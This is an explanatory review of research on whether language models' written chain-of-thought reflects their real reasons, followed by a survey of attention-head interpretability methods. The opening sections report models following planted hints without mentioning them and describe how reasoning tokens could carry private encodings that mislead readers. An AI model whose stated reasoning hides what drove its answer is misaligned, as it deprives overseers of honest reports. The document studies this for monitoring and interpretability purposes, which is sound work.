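A reasoning step can be important without giving the real reason for the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. They arranged the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the chosen answers and never mentioned the pattern.

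In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints to the answer in the prompt and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, which depended more on model family and training method than on size. These rates are rough, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned the hint.

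A model's stated reasoning can omit what influenced its answer even when no one has planted a hint in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must have been wrong, and something other than the facts probably determined the answers.

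Barez and colleagues argue that many researchers ignore this problem. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used written reasoning, and it labeled 217 as relying on that reasoning to explain how a model works.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of that paper. They argue that reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a large network. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the responses that followed a hint did not mention it. But when they replaced the reasoning in such responses with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers.

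They also sampled many responses per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it rose to about 90% in one model. This is weaker support than it appears. If each response mentions the hint with a probability of 13%, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is

$$1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89$$

and someone who reads a single response would still miss the hint most of the time. For hints hidden in formatting or metadata, more samples made little difference. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

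Macar and colleagues showed how a hint can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned. They took 40 responses in which a model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it, copied the first few sentences of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had also made the model less likely to backtrack, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the written steps do lead to the answer, but the unmentioned hint slightly biases each step towards it.

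This limits what any heat map over reasoning can reveal. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses gradients to compare how strongly an answer depends on the prompt and on the reasoning, and treats greater dependence on the reasoning as a sign of faithfulness. A response nudged by a hint could score well on that measure. A heat map of the response would correctly highlight the biased steps, but finding the hint would require tracing those steps back to the prompt, as CAGE and similar methods try to do. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) also found that the reasoning's influence and its faithfulness do not always go together.

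### Easy and hard tasks

Many of the hint tests use questions that a model could answer without writing anything down. On harder tasks, it may need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues on this basis in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it leaves things out. It compares the reasoning to a scratchpad for tasks that take planning or memory. Du and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

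In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how far the reasoning text constrains the answer. They took correct responses from Gemma-2-9B, put an error into one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Task | Accuracy without changes | Errors carried through |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
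| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics problems had different kinds of error from the other two sets, but that does not explain the trend. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the rate was still 3.9% on GSM8K and reached 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic in BBH.

However, a model that finds a task hard is also worse at spotting mistakes. It may follow a wrong step because it can't tell that the step is wrong, even if its own reasoning would normally have contributed little to the answer. Jia and Mu acknowledge that their measure mixes task difficulty with model competence. They also say they tested whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation.

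*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning became more common as problems got harder, with more skipped steps and contradictions. On easy problems, the usual fault was a justification made up after the fact. The claim that reasoning is more faithful on hard tasks is well supported if it means that the answer depends more on the written reasoning, but the evidence that the reasoning is more complete is much weaker. These findings are compatible because a model can depend heavily on what it writes and still leave out part of how it reached the answer. A heat map over the reasoning is more likely to show something that affected the answer when the task is hard, while on an easy task the model may have ignored the highlighted step.

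### Reasoning tokens as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe how text can influence an answer without explaining it. They imagine a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. That person would write whatever helps with the next step, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the thinking in between. A language model is in a similar position because only the tokens carry information from one prediction to the next. Programs that run the model store some internal vectors to save time, but the model could recompute them all from the tokens.

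Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0=1$$

Suppose a program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and needs all five numbers to compute the next one, 42. Someone who saw only the list could not be sure how the program computed 42, because the list does not contain the rule. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well for the program but mislead anyone who took it literally.

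This shows only that such private codes are possible, and Levy and colleagues did not measure how often language models use them. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of thought left accuracy close to its original level across eight model configurations and three datasets. Shuffling the individual words lowered it much more. Reordering sentences should disrupt an argument but need not disrupt a set of stored results, so the finding fits the whiteboard picture fairly well. But the drop after shuffling words suggests that the models still relied on phrases in something like their ordinary form.

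On this account, a high score on a reasoning token means that later predictions depended on it, but doesn't show what the token stood for in the model's computation. In the second version of the Catalan program, an accurate heat map for the final 52 would highlight the 24 but would not show that the program had calculated with 14.

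## Studies of individual attention heads and internal features

To find out what a token represented in the model's computation, a researcher has to examine the vector at its position and the attention heads that read that vector.

The first studies of this kind looked for heads with a single recognisable function. The best known are induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later another "Aunt", an induction head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copies it, which makes "Sally" a likely next word. It can do this because an earlier head has attended from "Sally" to the word before it and added a record of "Aunt" to the vector at "Sally". The induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches that record. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in small attention-only models in 2021, and a year later Olsson and colleagues linked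 it to learning from examples in a prompt. Even in this simple case, a heat map of the induction head does not show that it attends to "Sally" because of information added by another head.

### Retrieval heads and heads with several roles

In 2024, Wu and colleagues identified retrieval heads, which copy words from a long context into the answer. When the model generates a token, a retrieval head attends mainly to an earlier occurrence of the same token. *DySCO* (2026) reports that these heads make up less than 5% of all heads.

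Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, tested whether a fixed list of heads can describe retrieval. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to repeat it. At each step, they counted a head as active if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model generated. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at each step, and 238 were active at least once.

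Lin and colleagues' data suggest that a list of the 100 most frequent retrieval heads includes nearly all the active ones, although they conclude that it misses most of them. They measure overlap by dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the overlap can't exceed about 0.13, and they found 0.12. The model seems to use a pool of about a tenth of its heads, with a different selection for each token.

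Masking the active heads at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. This partly follows from the definition of active heads, which are the ones attending to the right token at that step. A method such as AT2, which gives each head one coefficient for all tokens, may therefore find the right group of heads without identifying which of them copied a particular word.

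Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. A label such as "induction head" therefore describes what a head does on only some texts.

### What the first feature graphs left out

Because one vector can hold many pieces of information, researchers often split it up with a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns a large set of directions, or features, and approximates the vector at position $i$ as a sum of a few of them:

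$$x_i = \sum_m z_{im}\,v_m + e_i$$

Here $v_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $z_{im}$ is its activation (zero for most features), and $e_i$ is the error. Ideally each feature has one meaning, such as "the previous word was a title". Researchers usually infer the meaning from texts that activate the feature strongly.

A feature graph shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. Anthropic introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders, networks that imitate those blocks using sparse features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains two further steps. An error term adds back the difference between each block and its transcoder, so the replacement gives the original output on that prompt, though not on others. The method then freezes attention and normalisation, as some versions of relevance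 propagation do, which makes every influence between features linear.

Whatever directed the attention therefore receives no attribution. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original feature graph for this prompt has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first mention to the output "Sally". The edge shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that word rather than another.

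The graph also adds up all routes between two features, which hides which heads carried the information. Separating the routes afterwards is difficult because there are so many. In a model with 32 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream at each layer, so there are $33^5$, or about 39 million, routes across five layers.

### QK attribution and head loadings

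In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published a way to fill both gaps. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the vector at the query position and also in the vector at the key position. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

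$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} z_{im}\,z_{jn}\,\frac{(v_mW_Q)\cdot(v_nW_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \text{constant and error terms}$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. Each term in the attention score gives the contribution of one query feature paired with one key feature, and sorting the terms by size shows which pairs account for most of the score. Kamath and colleagues call this QK attribution.

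In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" that ends with "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature on the query side interacted with a "token after Mary" feature on the key side. Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles interacted with each other. If the first pair contributed 3.0 to the attention score, the second pair 2.0 and the two cross terms 0.1 each, the total would be 5.2. A reader couldn't tell from the total alone that it came mostly from two largely independent interactions.

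Head loadings then measure how much each head contributed to an edge of the graph. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in the next layer, at positions $i_s$ and $i_t$ and with activations $z_s$ and $z_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$L_h = a^h_{i_t i_s}\; z_s z_t\;\big(v_s W_V^h W_O^h\big)\cdot v_t$$

A head with a large attention weight still gets a small loading if what it copies doesn't point in the direction of the target feature. The formula works because this version of the graph has features in the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one attention layer. But in this version, the influences that pass through feed-forward blocks are no longer linear, and the graph may describe them correctly only for inputs very close to the prompt.

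QK attribution explains attention scores, but not attention weights. If a token has a score of 5 and 99 other tokens have a score of 0, its weight is 0.60. If one of the others had a score of 8 instead, the first token's weight would fall to 0.05, even though its own score and the feature pairs that produce it would be unchanged. Kamath and colleagues could inspect the scores at every position, including negative contributions, but had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered to a token's weight. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which affects the scores but does not appear in the features.

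### Aunt Sally, multiple choice and bananas

In the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". QK attribution showed that these heads attended to "Sally" for two overlapping reasons: a general tendency to attend to names, and a more specific match on features for the names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. They attribute the difference to self-repair.

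Heads that attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt" first carried the features to "Sally", mostly because "first name" features on the query side matched "title preceding name" features on the key side. This is close to the standard account of induction, except that the match is partly on meaning. But the explanation leaves out position, so it does not show which name the model would choose if the text mentioned two aunts.

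The multiple-choice prompt asks in which year World War II ended and offers 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The first graph had an edge from the letter B in the prompt to the answer B, which again did not explain why the model chose B. QK attribution found a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. This feature interacted with one at the end of the prompt that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. A constant term in the query also favoured correct answers regardless of the prompt. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and, in some runs, adding it to A or C, again only in the attention calculation. The results supported the proposed mechanism.

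This explains how the model found the option it had already marked as correct, but not how it recognised that 1945 was the right year. The graph suggests that features for 1945 and the end of the war combine. Error nodes, which stand for everything the features fail to reconstruct, hid the inputs from other positions.

When a prompt asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, the model answered "Yes", and when "red" replaced "yellow", it answered "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the color of bananas and compare it with the color in the prompt, but they found no clear evidence of this. In both cases, the decisive features received strong input from fairly generic features at "banana", but through different attention heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another does when it doesn't. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow"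 with "red" in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second and the answer changed to "No". The same heads behaved similarly when the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23. Because "banana" receives attention either way, an attention map averaged over heads could look almost the same for both answers.

### One head across many texts

All these explanations come from single prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying heads over a broad range of texts. It displays a head's attention on many examples, together with the features behind it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, even heads that looked familiar from one task turned out to do other things.

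Earlier work had found a head that helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also attends between parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability", and between the two parts of a year, since the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776". When they plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. This is good evidence that the head does three unrelated things, though Luger and colleagues had not yet split it into three simpler heads that together reproduce it.

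When Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The examples and the features had both been consistent with a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the heat maps nor QK attribution had revealed the cutoff, because explanations can be correct for each example without giving a correct general rule.

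None of the strongest examples for the head that selects multiple-choice answers were multiple-choice questions. The head also attended to relevant content in sentiment classification and dialogue, through different features in each. Luger and colleagues think it is probably doing the same thing across these tasks, copying whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they checked only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test.

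A third head attended mostly between places, people and teams. In one text it attended from the "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from the "Nets", the team he is better known for. This suggested that the head attends to whatever does not belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

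In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's matrices turn them into queries and keys, the average falls to −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries. The head therefore gives low scores to the pairs a reader would expect it to connect. Someone who saw a strong link from "France" to "Kyoto" on a heat map might well conclude that the model treats Kyoto as a French city.

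On ordinary texts the pattern was much less tidy. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head gave 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution showed a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambia features at the position of "a". The later head attended there because of these features, not because of the word itself. This is token mixing traced to a particular head, and the later head's attention map alone would not have revealed it.

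Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention to 0.08, which supports the explanation. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87. A mismatch between countries therefore seems to be only part of the reason for the attention from "Ivory".

### Labels that store the class of a sentence

Models can store information at apparently irrelevant words as a regular part of how they work. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters a list of sentences with made-up labels and had them label a new sentence. For instance, pleasant sentences were labeled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar".

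About twenty heads in the middle layers encode the class of each sentence in the vector at the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in later layers match the class of the new sentence against these stored classes and copy the matching labels. A heat map of these later heads would highlight several copies of "bar", which the heads attend to because the sentences before those labels were unpleasant.

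Gao and Gao tested this with pairs of prompts that differed in only one part. They measured the margin, which is the log probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. On prompts with six examples, replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class lowered the margin by 2.87. Copying only the changed keys at the label positions, in the layers with the later heads, into the original run lowered it by 2.35. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by 0.08. The label positions therefore pass on the sentence's class, and little else about the sentence affects the answer.

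Attention to the start of the prompt (the sink) is also meaningful in this circuit, because it depends on whether a label has repeated. Until one has, the later heads attend to the sink and favour neither label. Then a signal from earlier layers lowers the sink's score, and the heads begin to attend to the labels.

None of the writing heads accounted for more than 5% of the effect, and no head added more than 0.2 to the logit directly. Disabling six writing heads had no more effect than disabling six random heads in the same layers. About 60% of the effect of changing a class passed through the later heads, so a substantial part took other routes. These checks are stricter than those in most studies of heads, because Gao and Gao compared each group with random heads and confirmed it on new prompts. But the task has only two labels and a rigid format, which makes such checks much easier than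 they would be for ordinary writing.

### Superposition and the work of explaining a head

A single attention head may be the wrong unit to explain if a behaviour is spread across many heads, a possibility researchers call attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features that could combine the attention patterns of several heads in an 18-layer model. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They describe these results as preliminary. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads, but as of May 2026 they had no confirmed example in a real language model.

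*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) attributes a practical weakness of head loadings to superposition. The loadings often spread over so many heads that the resulting circuit isn't simple. One response is to replace the heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a substitute for an attention layer, called Lorsa, with thousands of simpler heads that are mostly inactive. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, combined Lorsa with transcoders in February 2026, according to the page for its software package *Llamascopium*. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone graph the resulting circuits for Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features behind each attention score. Luger and colleagues point out that each Lorsa head can copy only one direction, so a single behaviour such as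 copying any repeated word gets split into many parts. The rules for where these heads attend can also remain complicated.

Studying heads individually also takes a lot of work. Luger and colleagues presented four heads in detail, but understood one only partially and were unsure whether another did one thing or many. At one working day per head, a person would need about four years to study the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and might still miss something like the cutoff at 1986 in each one.

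### Automatic explanations of attention

Several recent methods try to reduce this work. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method that needs no trained features. ACC++ uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix that compares queries with keys into separate channels. It then identifies what each earlier component wrote into each channel, and each such contribution is called a signal. It ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them in order, starting with the largest effect and recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight drops below a threshold. Repeating this for every head involved gives a graph for the whole prompt.

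ACC++ works with the attention weight, so it accounts for competition between positions, which QK attribution does not. Franco and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should end with "Mary". The table compares the size of its graphs with the size of those from an earlier version that used attention scores. The last column gives the share of signals for which another language model wrote a description that fitted the relevant texts significantly better than random texts.

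| Model | Edges, earlier version | Edges, ACC++ | Signals with a fitting description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The graphs are much smaller, but the test for descriptions is lenient, and more than two-thirds of the signals in the largest model still failed it. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size. Franco and colleagues also note that the threshold is a rule of thumb, and that the method doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward block to write a signal. The method did find that the head that copies the name in GPT-2 receives different signals depending on which name comes first, although it does the same job in both cases. A fixed description of the head would miss this difference.

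*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) also uses singular vectors. It generates descriptions for the top three in every head of Llama 3.2-1B, which allows one head to have several roles.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses, such as whether a word belongs to the category in a question. They average the products of queries and keys for pairs that match on this property and subtract the average for pairs that don't:

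$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,k^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\big]$$

The remainder shows which directions in the queries and keys represent the property. In Llama-3.1-8B, five directions were enough to represent five categories, including fruits and animals. When Lee and colleagues swapped the keys of two words along these directions, much of the attention moved from one word to the other, far more than when they used random directions. Some attention stayed on the original word, so the head was also using information they had not identified. The method can measure how much of each attention score remains unexplained, but it can only test for properties that someone has thought of.

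Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extract rules from GPT-2 Small. In one example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" makes "English" more likely. About 100 rules of this type describe most of the features they studied reasonably well, though less so in later layers. Over a quarter of the features also had a rule that suppresses them, even in the first layer. "Montreal", for instance, could prevent the prediction of "English". People who inspect only texts in which a feature is active, or heat maps of its strongest examples, will tend to miss such rules because the suppressing word keeps the feature inactive.

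### Models trained to use less attention

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every attention weight. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the query and key, and a closed gate blocks all copying between the two positions. Further training then keeps as few gates open as possible while holding the prediction loss below a limit $\tau$:

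$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[\text{open gates in layer } l\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}\le\tau$$

GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its connections open, and OLMo-7B with 0.44%. On average, each head in GPT-2 had far less than one open connection per position. A head can close all its gates at a position, so it doesn't need an attention sink to avoid copying anything.

Draye and colleagues found that 61 heads account for 90% of the ordinary GPT-2's preference for the right letter when it copies a sequence. The sparse model needed only 9, most of which showed a clear induction pattern. Across several tasks, circuits in the sparse models had 5 to 97 times fewer connections between positions. Feature graphs were also easier to read. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with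 more than forty in the ordinary model. Calculating each head's contribution to a graph took minutes instead of hours.

The sparse models are slightly worse at prediction, with a target loss of 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. OLMo kept most of its performance on a selection of other benchmarks. The training texts were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so it is unclear whether such sparse attention would be enough for long documents or long reasoning. Draye and colleagues made feature graphs only for GPT-2, because training the transcoders for OLMo would have taken too much computation.

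*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need for this extra training as the method's main limitation. For someone explaining a model already in use, a more serious problem is that the sparse version is a different model. It makes similar predictions, but the extra training may have changed how it reaches them. A clear attention map of the sparse version is evidence about the original only if intervening on the same heads in the original shows that they matter there too.
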